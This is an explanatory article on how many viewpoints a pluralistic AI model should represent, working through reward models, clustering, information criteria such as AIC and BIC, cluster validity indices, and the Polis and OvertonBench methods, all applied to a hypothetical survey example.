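# How many distinct viewpoints a pluralistic AI model should represent, and who decides

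## What it means for a model to represent a number of viewpoints

Pluralistic alignment is the training or design of AI systems to reflect several human viewpoints instead of one average. A viewpoint here is a position, or a pattern of positions, that a system treats as a single unit. Somebody has to choose the number of viewpoints, usually written K, and that choice determines which people find their own view in a model's answers and which find only a similar one.

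The same survey can support very different numbers of viewpoints. Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) sorts more than 10,000 American adults into nine political types by their answers to 30 questions. Four types are on the Democratic side and four on the Republican side, with a "Tuned-Out Middle" between them (TribLive, 2026). Merging the four types on each side would produce two camps, but someone would still have to decide where to put the middle type. A chatbot trained on these respondents as two camps would represent Democrats who disagree about crime with a single "Democratic" answer. With nine types, it could tell those Democrats apart, but it would have fewer respondents to learn each type from, and an answer that included every type's view would run to nine paragraphs.

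### Reward models and clustering

Developers train language models partly on human preferences. Annotators read a prompt and two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward model, which scores answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one over the other. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer y to answer z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r is the score. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer y, the fitted gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the model they started with.

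A developer who trains one reward model on everybody has set K, the number of viewpoints represented, at 1, perhaps without realising it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies the voting rule that this model applies to people who disagree. Given unlimited comparisons and a free score for every answer, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers exactly as the Borda rule does, by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject. The score also doesn't record who chose what. With one comparison per annotator, the data look the same whether the whole population is indifferent or two firm camps of equal size oppose each other. The last training step can then widen a margin. Under the standard formula, it multiplies each answer's starting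 probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours higher scores. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 5, a 60–40 split among annotators becomes roughly 88–12 in the model's output.

Clustering is the common way to represent more than one viewpoint. An analyst describes each person with a list of numbers, such as their answers to a survey, and looks for groups of people whose lists are similar. In k-means, the best-known procedure, the analyst chooses the number of groups, K, and picks K starting centres. The procedure assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its people, and repeats these two steps until nobody changes group. The result is a partition, a division in which everyone belongs to exactly one group. Because the analyst sets K in advance, k-means produces nine groups when K is nine, even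 if the population has only two distinct groups or none.

### People, groups and positions

In a hypothetical survey, people answer yes or no to ten statements. Group A makes up 60% of the sample, group B 30% and group C 10%. A's typical answer is "yes" to all ten statements, B's is "no" to all ten, and C's is "no" to the first eight and "yes" to the last two. Each person has a 0.9 probability of giving their group's typical answer to each statement, independently of their other answers.

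| | Share of sample | Statements 1–8 | Statements 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | yes | yes |
| Group B | 30% | no | no |
| Group C | 10% | no | yes |
| Whole sample, answering "yes" | | 58% | 66% |

Whether C gets its own viewpoint depends first on whether we count people, groups or positions. If we count people, there are as many viewpoints as people the pollster recruited, and few of them need agree on everything, since there are 1,024 possible ways to fill in the sheet. If we count groups, there are the three that the example specifies. If we count positions on any one statement, there are two, yes and no.

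These counts give different results for the same individual. A typical member of C takes the less popular side on the first eight statements and the more popular side on the last two. The smallest share on any statement is 34%, so no single position is held by only a tenth of the sample, but C's combination of positions is rare. A system that counts positions statement by statement will therefore never find C, while one that counts groups of people may find it if K is large enough.

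Group C is hard to find. Two members of the same group differ on an average of 1.8 of the ten statements, because a random tenth of each person's answers depart from the group's view. A member of B and a member of C differ on about 3.1, compared with 8.2 for A and B and 6.9 for A and C. An analyst who asks for two groups will almost certainly get A as one group and B and C merged as the other. The merged group answers "no" to statements 9 and 10 by 70 to 30, so C's members are assigned a view that nine in ten of them reject. The case for a third group rests on two statements and a tenth of the people, and reasonable analysts could disagree about whether that is enough.

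### Three kinds of pluralism

The meaning of K also depends on what the model is supposed to do with disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three aims in *Position*, and most later work has adopted them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate all three in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with one invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

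An Overton-pluralistic model states every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. On car-free streets, the model would set out the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions and for keeping current access. K is the size of the window. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They suggest that researchers could survey people, cluster the replies, and drop any answer below a minimum level of support. K depends on both the clustering and the minimum. If a viewpoint is a whole pattern of ten answers, a minimum of 5% keeps C and a minimum of 15% removes it. If the window is too wide, the model lends weight to a position that has little support, a danger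 Sorensen and colleagues call "bothsidesism".

A steerable model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would work out what that priority implies for the streets. For this kind of model, K is the number of perspectives available to choose from. If only A and B are available, a member of C has to choose B and accept a typical answer that is wrong for C on two statements in ten. Sorensen and colleagues also worry that attributes that are too broad hide differences among the people they represent.

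A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. If half the city wants broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers should fall in those proportions over many runs. This doesn't require dividing people into groups. A model that says "yes" 58% of the time to statements 1–8 and 66% of the time to statements 9–10 matches the sample on every statement, whether or not group C exists. But checking the match group by group requires choosing K, the number of groups. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size that favour an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that gives each group the other's probability reproduces the overall split exactly but is wrong by 0.6 about each group.

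Some of these aims have been studied much more than others. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available by 14 October 2026 and sorted 29 papers by aim and reference population, placing some papers more than once. Of the 38 placements, 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 4 Overton pluralism. All four Overton papers treat the population as a whole, and none examines whether different groups would draw up different lists of reasonable views. The counts reflect the survey's strict entry rules as well as the state of the field, but they suggest that Overton pluralism, the aim for which K matters most visibly, also has the least evidence.

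### Training, evaluation and output

Developers and researchers set K at three points, and nothing forces the three numbers to agree.

In training, K is usually the number of reward models. The developer clusters the annotators and fits a separate reward model to each cluster. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira, 2025) explains that clusters that are too fine leave too little data for each reward model, while clusters that are too coarse hide differences inside them. Experimenters sometimes avoid this problem. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) fixes the number of "preference modes" in advance, so that mistakes in finding the modes do not obscure the effect of training on them separately. That is a sensible control, but it does not examine the choice of K. The modes also differ in style rather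 than meaning, so it is doubtful that a voter would recognise them as viewpoints.

Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026) varied the number of user groups in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. They keep a single language model but judge each of its answers against the past rewards of the user's own group, so that users who are easy to please do not dominate the training. They tested the method on the film histories of about 6,000 people, where the model had to pick the film a user watched next. It was right 73.0% of the time with one group, 75.7% with 20 and 74.1% with 50. The gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was 6.9 percentage points at 20 groups and 26.9 at 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the wide gap at 50 to groups with too few examples. Part of it may be chance, since the worst of many small groups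 will tend to score below the worst of a few large ones even if training treats them all alike. The best number of groups also depended on the goal, since accuracy peaked at 25 groups while the gap was smallest at 20. The experiment shows that changing only the number of groups produces a different model, though taste in films is very different from political conviction.

In evaluation, K is the number of viewpoints that count as full coverage. A coverage score divides the number of viewpoints an answer represents by the number on the evaluator's list. An answer that puts A's case and B's case scores 2/2 if the evaluator recognises two viewpoints. If the evaluator recognises three, it scores 2/3, or 0.9 if each group is weighted by its size. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer covering the largest and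 one small one would score 0.33, or about 0.66 with weights.

Some evaluators set the number of viewpoints in a test before any model answers. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a model to list several perspectives in one reply. They used a language model to add perspectives to their data so that every situation had at least five. A question on which people hold only two views would still have at least five. Their trained three-billion-parameter model averaged 54.6 on an automated test of coverage when the reference list held five perspectives and 42.3 when it held ten. The questions also differed, so the longer list cannot be assumed to explain the whole drop.

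*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada et al., 2026) breaks people's replies into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model covers. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares a model's output with individual human responses and needs no preset categories. A score for claims and a score for groups can both be called coverage, but they measure different things.

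In the output, K is the number of positions an answer states, the only one of the three that users see. C could have its own reward model and be on the evaluator's list, yet still be left out of an answer that has room for only two positions. Two is a common choice. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, and grouped the raters on each issue by their answer to a "for or against" question. The "balanced" answers gave each side one short paragraph and closed by acknowledging the trade-offs. Approval of these answers differed between the sides by less than 5% on average, and was less than 10% lower than approval of answers written wholly from the rater's own side.

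That is strong evidence that two opposed positions can share an answer. It does not extend to a third position, because the balanced answers never included one. Stray and colleagues expect adding positions to have drawbacks, since one group may like an answer less once it includes another group's case, and a longer answer is harder to read. A coverage score does not reflect these drawbacks, because it never falls when an answer includes more positions.

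A model can also pick one group at random for each reply instead of listing them all. K then affects the replies through the groups' weights. Wu and Bodhwani point out that when every group has equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can raise its influence although nobody has changed their mind. In the ten-statement sample, 58% of people say "yes" on statements 1–8, and a model with one group answers "yes" at the same rate. With two equally weighted groups, A against B and C together, the figure drops to 50%. With A, B and C as three equally weighted groups, it drops to 37%, so most of the model's replies go against the majority. Weighting the groups by size holds the figure at 58% for every K, but then the model draws on C in only one reply out of ten.

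## Fit against complexity: information criteria

Fit alone cannot determine the number of groups, because adding a group never makes the fit worse. In k-means, fit is the total squared distance between people and the centre of their group. Splitting a group in two gives each half a centre closer to its own members, so the total falls, and it reaches zero when there are as many viewpoints as respondents. An information criterion is a score that combines fit with a penalty for each added group, so another group improves the score only if the gain in fit outweighs the penalty. Unlike the silhouette score, which measures how separate the groups are, it requires a probability model of how people answer.

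### Latent class models

For surveys with yes-or-no answers, the usual choice is a latent class model. It assumes that everyone belongs to one of K classes that the analyst cannot observe. Class k makes up a share π_k of the population, and its members answer "yes" to statement j with probability θ_kj. Within a class, answers to different statements are independent. As Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025) explain in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, this means that class membership has to account for every association between the answers. The probability of a completed answer sheet x is then

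P(x) = Σ_k π_k Π_j θ_kj^(x_j) (1 − θ_kj)^(1 − x_j)

where x_j is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", Σ adds over the classes and Π multiplies over the statements. Multiplying P(x) over everyone in the sample gives the likelihood, L. Software searches for the shares and probabilities that make L as large as possible. The fitted model doesn't place anyone wholly in one class, as k-means does. It might give a person an 82% chance of belonging to one class, 10% for another and 8% for a third.

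Each class in the ten-statement survey has ten "yes" probabilities. The K class shares add up to 1, so only K − 1 of them are free parameters. A model with K classes therefore has 11K − 1 parameters, which gives 10 for one class, 21 for two and 32 for three, so a third class adds 11. With longer questionnaires, each class adds more parameters. In *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (2026), a four-class model has about 195 parameters for only 400 observations.

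### AIC and BIC

The two best-known criteria are the Akaike information criterion and the Bayesian information criterion. Lower is better for both.

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of parameters, n is the number of people in the sample, and ln L is the natural logarithm of the highest likelihood the model can reach. The two scores treat fit in the same way and differ only in the penalty they add for each parameter, which is 2 in AIC and ln n in BIC. The BIC penalty is 4.6 for 100 people and 6.9 for 1,000.

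The penalties differ because the criteria have different aims. AIC aims to choose the model that will best predict new data. A model looks better on the sample it was fitted to than it will on a new one, because it has partly learned noise. Under standard conditions this inflates 2 ln L by about 2p on average, and AIC's penalty corrects for it. BIC aims to choose the most probable model. A Bayesian analyst would average the likelihood over all the parameter values that seemed possible beforehand, which lowers the score of a model with many parameters because the average includes all the values that fit badly. BIC approximates this average while ignoring the details of the analyst's prior beliefs, as Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018) explain in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*. With enough data, and if the true model is among the candidates, BIC selects the true number of classes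 under fairly general conditions, while AIC tends to select too many. A variant called AIC3 uses a penalty of 3 per parameter and does well with latent class models, for reasons that Celeux and colleagues call mostly mysterious.

The criteria often disagree on real opinion data. *Preference classes in society for coastal marine protected areas* reports a survey of public preferences in which BIC was lowest with two classes, at 2,130 against 2,137 for three. AIC kept falling up to five classes, the most the researchers tried. They concluded that the criteria gave no clear answer and chose three classes, partly because these were easier to interpret.

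### Group C and the size of the sample

Groups A, B and C follow a latent class model exactly, so it is possible to calculate how much a third class improves the fit. A two-class model merges B and C, and 30% of the merged class say "yes" to each of statements 9 and 10. The model treats these answers as independent, so its predictions for the merged class are wrong:

| Answers to statements 9 and 10 | True share of B and C together | Share under the two-class model |
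|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 21% | 9% |
| One of each | 18% | 42% |
| No to both | 61% | 49% |

A third class corrects the error. The average gain in ln L for each member of B or C is 0.21 ln(0.21/0.09) + 0.18 ln(0.18/0.42) + 0.61 ln(0.61/0.49), or about 0.159. B and C make up 40% of the sample and both criteria use 2 ln L, so the average gain per person sampled is 2 × 0.4 × 0.159, or about 0.127. The total gain grows in proportion to the sample size n, while AIC's penalty for the 11 parameters stays at 22 and BIC's rises only with the logarithm of n.

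| People sampled | Members of C | Gain in 2 ln L | AIC's charge | BIC's charge | Groups by AIC | Groups by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 12.7 | 22 | 50.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 400 | 40 | 50.9 | 22 | 65.9 | 3 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 127 | 22 | 76.0 | 3 | 3 |

AIC switches to three groups at about 175 people and BIC at about 545. These figures ignore the noise that the extra parameters also fit, which adds roughly 11 to the gain on average. With that included, AIC is close to a toss-up at 100 people, and BIC would typically switch at around 440. Individual samples will vary around these values.

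Whether BIC detects group C, a tenth of the population, therefore depends on the sample size. If one city polled 400 residents and another polled 1,000, and both used BIC, the first would probably train its model on two viewpoints and the second on three, even if the two populations held identical opinions. BIC is working as intended here, since ten or even forty members of C are modest evidence for a new group. But a result of two groups from 400 people means only that the sample did not justify a third under BIC's penalty, and the third group may still exist.

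### Sorting people and predicting answers

BIC is a guide to how many classes it takes to describe the pattern of answers. A developer who plans to train one reward model per group also needs to know whether annotators can be sorted into those groups with any confidence. The integrated completed likelihood, or ICL, adds a penalty for doubtful sorting. In the form that *Model based clustering of multinomial count data* (2022) uses, again with lower values better,

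ICL = BIC − 2 Σ_i Σ_k w_ik ln w_ik

where w_ik is the fitted probability that person i belongs to class k. The added term is zero if everyone clearly belongs to one class, and it grows as memberships become uncertain.

Celeux and colleagues illustrate the difference with 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, which form two obvious clusters by length and waiting time. BIC slightly favours three components and ICL clearly favours two. The extra component captures the irregular shape of one cluster, which a single bell curve doesn't fit well. *Choosing the number of clusters in a finite mixture model* (2014) draws the same distinction between BIC, which estimates the number of components in the model, and ICL, which estimates the number of clusters in the data. A single cluster may take several components to describe.

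ICL penalises adding group C much more heavily than BIC does. Of the people in B and C, 18% say "yes" to one of statements 9 and 10 and "no" to the other. Those answers are equally likely from either group, so the model can use only the groups' sizes, which give odds of three to one for B. Uncertainty about membership, most of it about these people, adds about 0.120 per person to ICL and almost cancels the gain of 0.127. ICL would still favour two groups in a sample of 10,000. This result is useful to a developer who must assign every annotator to a reward model, but it is a poor guide for building an Overton-pluralistic model, which has to include C's combination of views even if the developer can't tell who holds it.

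Held-out prediction has the same aim as AIC but uses a test instead of a formula. The analyst fits each model to part of the sample, measures how well it predicts the rest, and stops adding groups when the predictions stop improving. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried different values of K in *MoPLEx*, a method for learning several groups' preferences from rankings of AI answers. Their data came from 12 user profiles, and using more than 12 groups did not significantly improve accuracy. That is encouraging, but the profiles were designed to be distinct. A developer with real annotators has no such list to check against, and a group that improves predictions for a tenth of people on two questions in ten will barely change average accuracy.

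### When the model is slightly wrong

BIC's guarantee assumes that the true model is among the candidates. A Bayesian analyst can also treat K, the number of groups, as unknown, assign a prior probability to each possible value, and update those probabilities with the data. If the model describes each group's shape correctly, the updated probabilities settle on the true number as the sample grows. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* that this fails if the assumed shape is even slightly wrong.

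Their theorem concerns data from a distribution that no finite mixture of the assumed components reproduces exactly, although mixtures with enough components come as close as one likes. The components must also satisfy some mild conditions, which bell curves do. Then for every fixed number k,

Pr(K = k | first N observations) → 0 as N → ∞

As data accumulate, the probability of any fixed number of groups goes to zero. This happens because the analyst's beliefs concentrate on distributions ever closer to the true one, and mixtures of at most k components can't get arbitrarily close to it, whatever k is. Suppose that a single real group has slightly lopsided scores. One bell curve describes a small sample of them well. A larger sample reveals the lopsidedness, which a second curve can partly account for, and a still larger sample reveals the error that remains.

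Cai and colleagues saw this happen when they drew 99% of the data from two bell curves and 1% from a different distribution. The estimated number of groups kept climbing as the sample grew to 10,000. With gene data from mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the known number of cell types at 100 cells, then rose as they added more. Setting a maximum doesn't solve the problem, because when they allowed at most six groups, the estimate went to six for data that didn't have the shape the model assumed.

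A yes-or-no survey limits the number of classes, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it. Ten statements allow only 1,024 different answer sheets, and a model with one class per sheet could reproduce any population exactly. But a milder version of the problem remains. Suppose 90% of group A support statement 1 and 90% support statement 2. If the answers were independent, 1% would reject both, but because the statements are near-paraphrases, 3% do. Splitting A into two classes captures this link and raises 2 ln L by about 0.022 per person. With about 4,250 people, BIC would favor adding this fourth class, even though it results from the questionnaire's wording. Pew Research Center's typology, which also relied on BIC in an automated search, used a survey of more than 10,000 people.

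Bayesian nonparametric models don't fix K. The most common, the Dirichlet process mixture, assumes infinitely many components and uses more of them as data arrive. *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) explains that this model's estimates of K typically fail to settle on the true number, even when the components have the right shape, because the model keeps adding tiny extra clusters. The paper recommends putting a prior on K when the number of groups matters. Estimates are then guaranteed to settle on the true number only if the components have the right shape. Later work found that Dirichlet process mixtures can also settle on the true number if the analyst treats the setting that governs new clusters as unknown, but it is unclear whether this result covers the most widely used models.

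The evidence on how much this matters in practice is mixed. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) reports that, in simulated rankings with three built-in groups, a Dirichlet process mixture found the right number in 26 of 30 datasets in one set-up and 28 of 30 in another. In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) generated samples of 10,000 from four groups. The Dirichlet process mixtures tended to find too many groups, but two ways of condensing the results into a single partition gave four in all 50 datasets. The errors were larger when the model could not represent the slant of one group. The best of these methods then usually gave seven groups, and in the example they examined, four of the seven were pieces of the slanted group.

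Chaumeny and colleagues consider this kind of error moderate because an analyst can still interpret the pieces. That may be right for a biologist, but the error could be serious in a pluralistic model. If the developer gave each group equal weight, the people in the slanted group would get four-sevenths of the total weight.

### Robust methods and K as a summary

One response is to stop treating the model as exact. Coarsening, a robust method by Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson that Cai and colleagues mention, requires only that the model could have produced data close to those observed. In its usual approximation, the analyst scales down the log-likelihood as the sample grows, so that the data never carry more weight than a fixed number of people would. In a rough version applied to BIC with a cap of 1,000 people, group C brings a gain of 127, which exceeds the penalty of 76, so it stays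 in the model. The class that comes from the paraphrase brings a gain of only 22 and is dropped. With a cap of 400, C is dropped too, however many people the pollster interviews. Coarsening stops K from drifting upwards, but the analyst now has to decide how large a departure from the model to ignore.

The other response is to treat K as a summary of the population rather than a fact about it. A partition into three groups can be useful even if a finer one would fit better. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives similar advice about stars: the number of groups a criterion selects is not by itself a count of the real populations, and how many to keep depends partly on the scientific question. This position is sensible, but a summary has to be useful for some purpose, and people can disagree about the purpose.

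### Does the criterion make the choice neutral?

Using BIC to choose the number of groups would take politics out of the decision only if a true number exists, BIC recovers it from the data, nobody's earlier choices shaped it, and a system should represent exactly that many viewpoints.

It is much harder to accept that a true number of viewpoints exists in a real survey than in an invented one. Some populations divide into definite kinds, as brain cells apparently do, but opinions may shade into one another. Sorgente and colleagues state that in practice "there is no one true model". Different numbers may also fit the data about equally well. Celeux and colleagues fitted three components and then four to a well-known set of enzyme measurements and got almost the same curve. The evidence supported the two numbers almost equally, and a prior that favoured fewer components shifted the result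 towards three.

Even if there is a true number, recovering it takes a large enough sample, a nearly correct model and the right kind of data. Developers usually collect comparisons between two answers, and Li and colleagues show that such comparisons can't identify even two groups when those from the same person aren't linked. If half the population ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C, comparisons of two or three answers at a time look exactly the same as they would if the halves ranked them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Both accounts have the same likelihood, so no information criterion can distinguish them. In a test with four built-in groups, three methods based on pairwise comparisons put about 27% of the rankings in the right group, compared with 25% for guessing. Li and colleagues reached 71% by adding machine-generated answers and assuming that people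 would rank them last. A developer who records many comparisons from each annotator has more information than these methods had.

Whoever writes the questionnaire can have more influence over whether C is found than whoever picks the criterion. If the pollster drops statements 9 and 10, B and C become identical and no sample is large enough to separate them. If the pollster adds two more statements on which C sides with A, the gain from a third class rises from 0.127 to about 0.50 per person, and BIC finds C with about 125 people instead of 545.

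Analysts also overrule the criteria, and standard guidance encourages this. Sorgente and colleagues describe using the scores to narrow the field to three or fewer models, then judging which is most accurate and easiest to interpret. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) reports that AIC favoured five classes and BIC four. The researchers chose four, partly because the smallest of the five classes held 0.8% of the sample. In *When Teachers Smile or Frown* (2026), a study of emotions before and after a lecture, BIC favoured five groups for the first set of data, but the researchers chose three because two of the five had fewer than five members each. *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* kept four classes where BIC alone would have given two. The researchers used their own judgment in all three studies, and their choices may have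 been reasonable.

Even a perfect estimate that the population has three groups wouldn't establish that a model should give each of them a viewpoint. A developer can fix the questions, the sample size and the criterion before seeing the data, which stops anyone from picking K to get a result they like. But with 400 respondents, the choice between AIC and BIC would still determine whether group C has its own viewpoint, and the developer would know that when choosing.

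## How separate the groups are: cluster validity indices

An analyst can also choose K, the number of groups, without a probability model of how people answer. A cluster validity index scores a partition by how tight its groups are and how far apart they are. The analyst runs a clustering method at several values of K, scores each partition and keeps the one with the best score. Unlike BIC, this method doesn't rely on an assumed shape for each group, but every index has its own built-in definition of a group.

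### The silhouette score

The silhouette score compares each person's distance to their own group with their distance to the nearest other group. Let a be a person's average distance to the other members of their own group. Let b be their average distance to the members of another group, taking whichever group gives the smallest average. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 for someone much closer to their own group than to any other, 0 for someone on the border, and negative for someone who would fit better in another group. A person alone in a group scores 0 by convention. The analyst averages the score over everyone and picks the K with the highest average.

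In the ten-statement survey, take 100 people: 60 in group A, 30 in B and 10 in C. The distance between two people is the number of statements on which they differ. With the average distances between and within the groups, the scores are:

| | Two groups: a | b | s | Three groups: a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of A | 1.80 | 7.88 | 0.77 | 1.80 | 6.92 | 0.74 |
| Member of B | 2.13 | 8.20 | 0.74 | 1.80 | 3.08 | 0.42 |
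| Member of C | 2.78 | 6.92 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 3.08 | 0.42 |
| Mean | | | 0.74 | | | 0.61 |

The mean silhouette score is higher with two groups, so the analyst merges C into B. Even C's members score lower when C is separate. They are closer to the rest of their group than when merged with B, but B is then the nearest other group, only 3.08 statements away. Keeping similar groups separate lowers the silhouette score, whether or not the difference between them is real.

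With a large enough sample, BIC separates C, but the silhouette still doesn't, because it measures the shape of the data rather than the strength of the evidence. With 10,000 people, the mean silhouette would still be about 0.75 for two groups and 0.61 for three. C's small size also matters, in addition to its resemblance to B. If C sided with A on five statements and with B on the other five, two groups would still score higher than three, by 0.67 to 0.64, because a tenth of the people have little effect on the average. If C then grew to 20% of the sample and B shrank to 20%, three groups would score higher, by 0.64 to 0.61.

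The result also depends on the largest K the analyst tries. With 1,000 people, a partition that gave every distinct answer sheet its own group would score about 0.9, since most people share their exact answers with someone else and have an a of zero. That partition wouldn't be a useful summary of opinion, so analysts set a maximum K, but they can't use the index to choose that maximum.

The Calinski–Harabasz index is an older alternative. It divides the spread between groups by the spread within them, adjusting both for the number of groups:

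CH = [between-group spread / (K − 1)] / [within-group spread / (n − K)]

Here n is the number of people, and spread means total squared distance from a centre. For the same 100 people, the index is about 138 with two groups and 81 with three, so choosing the higher value also merges C.

### Populations with no groups

The silhouette is undefined when K is 1, because there is no second group to measure distance to. The Calinski–Harabasz index is also undefined, because it divides by K − 1. An analyst therefore can't use either index to conclude that a population is undivided. Low scores at every K above 1 may suggest it, but they are an unreliable sign.

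Suppose everyone in the survey belongs to group A, and their answers differ only in the random tenth that depart from A's view. Splitting these people by their answer to statement 1 gives a silhouette of about 0.38, even though the two "groups" hold the same opinions about everything else.

Opinion that forms a continuum can score even higher. Suppose people are spread evenly, with no gaps, along a single scale from wanting no immigration to wanting open borders. Cutting the scale in the middle still gives a mean silhouette of about 0.63, compared with 0.59 for three equal sections and 0.61 for the correct three-group partition of A, B and C. People near the cut score close to zero, but those at either end are much closer to their own half than to the other, which raises the average. An analyst who looked only at the mean would therefore report two camps, although checking individual scores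 might reveal the many people near the cut.

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set via the gap statistic*, proposed a comparison that allows for one group. The analyst measures W_k, the spread within groups when there are k of them, then generates artificial datasets with no groups and clusters those in the same way. The gap is

Gap(k) = E*[ln W_k] − ln W_k

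where E* is the average over the artificial datasets. A large gap means that k groups tighten the real data more than they would tighten structureless data. The usual rule takes the smallest k whose gap is at least Gap(k + 1) minus that gap's standard error. Since W_1 is simply the spread of the whole population, k can be 1. The people spread evenly along a scale look just like the artificial data, so the gap statistic should normally report one group for them.

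R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, a manual page for the statistical language R, gives an example in which the gap statistic correctly finds one cluster in 256 points from a single random cloud. But the analyst still has choices to make. The software offers five rules for choosing the number of groups from a series of gaps, and in one invented series the first peak is at three groups and the highest is at six. The analyst must also decide what data without groups would look like. One option spreads artificial people evenly over the range of each question. The other first rotates the axes to follow the main directions in the data, which makes more sense when answers to different questions are correlated, as political opinions usually are.

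Many analysts plot the spread within groups against K and look for an "elbow", the point after which adding groups reduces the spread little. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call the idea that this point gives the right number statistical folklore. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, turns it into a test. The statistic for k groups is the reduction in spread from adding the k-th group, divided by the reduction from adding the next one, minus 1. At every k, the analyst compares it with the same statistic on data without groups. Pérez-Reche notes that many procedures return more than one cluster even for unstructured data, and that real data often have structure at several levels, so several values of K can pass. In the ten-statement survey, the reduction is about 140 for the second group, 10 for the third and 5 for a fourth that splits A on one statement. This gives a sharp elbow at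 two groups and a faint one at three. Reporting both would be more informative than choosing one, but a developer still has to decide how many reward models to train.

Another check is stability under resampling, in which the analyst clusters many random subsamples and records how often the same people end up together. Half of a 100-person sample contains about five members of C, so a three-group run might isolate C once and an arbitrary piece of A the next time. With thousands of people, C would reappear far more reliably. A larger sample therefore makes small groups more likely to pass this check, as it does with BIC but not with the silhouette. Stability can't establish that a population is undivided, because a single group containing everyone is always perfectly stable.

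### How Polis forms groups

The silhouette already determines how many opinion groups people see in public consultations. Polis is an open-source web tool in which participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns those votes into groups:

1. It codes the votes as +1, −1 and 0, and fills each missing vote with the statement's average. It drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
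2. It reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which participants differ most. It moves people who cast few votes outwards, since the filled-in averages would otherwise pull them to the centre.
3. It runs k-means on the map, first with 100 small clusters to save computing time, then on those clusters with K from 2 to 5.
4. It selects the K with the best silhouette, but changes the display only when the same K has won four times in a row, so that the number of groups doesn't flicker as votes arrive.

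A conversation analysed this way can't have one group or six. The groups also reflect only the variation in votes that the map's two dimensions capture. In a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, 1,238 participants remained after filtering, and Polis divided them into a group that favoured Uber and one that opposed it. The first dimension accounted for 22% of the variation and the second for 6.2%, so almost three-quarters of it played no part in forming the groups. The second dimension mostly concerned regulation and was largely independent of attitudes to Uber. Small and colleagues noticed that the strongest opponents of regulation tended to be firmly for or against Uber, so the two-group partition separated people who shared a position on regulation.

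The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, says in *Opinion Groups* that there is "no one 'right way'" to detect groups. It concedes that k-means can find only a limited range of patterns, but values the method for being predictable and easy to interpret. The groups are meant to help participants think about "a handful" of positions instead of thousands of votes, and find statements that every group supports. A maximum of five groups suits that purpose well, but it is a much weaker basis for concluding that a country has at most five viewpoints on a subject.

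### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted the Polis method for OvertonBench, their test of how many viewpoints an AI answer represents. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, a sample meant to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. The test has 60 questions, 15 political and 45 about values and everyday life. Each participant answered three. They wrote a short statement of their own view, rated how well answers from eight language models from 2024 and 2025 represented that view, and voted on at least ten statements by other people. The study collected 28,992 ratings, but each question had only about 60 respondents.

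The researchers clustered the respondents to each question by their votes. They measured the distance between two people using only the statements both had voted on, instead of filling in missing votes. Their method starts a new group when someone is far from every existing group, and merges groups that are very similar. They tried all 54 combinations of two maximum numbers of groups (10 and 20), three distance thresholds, three outlier thresholds and three minimum group sizes (1, 3 and 5). They ran each combination with five random starts and, for each question, kept the run with the highest silhouette score.

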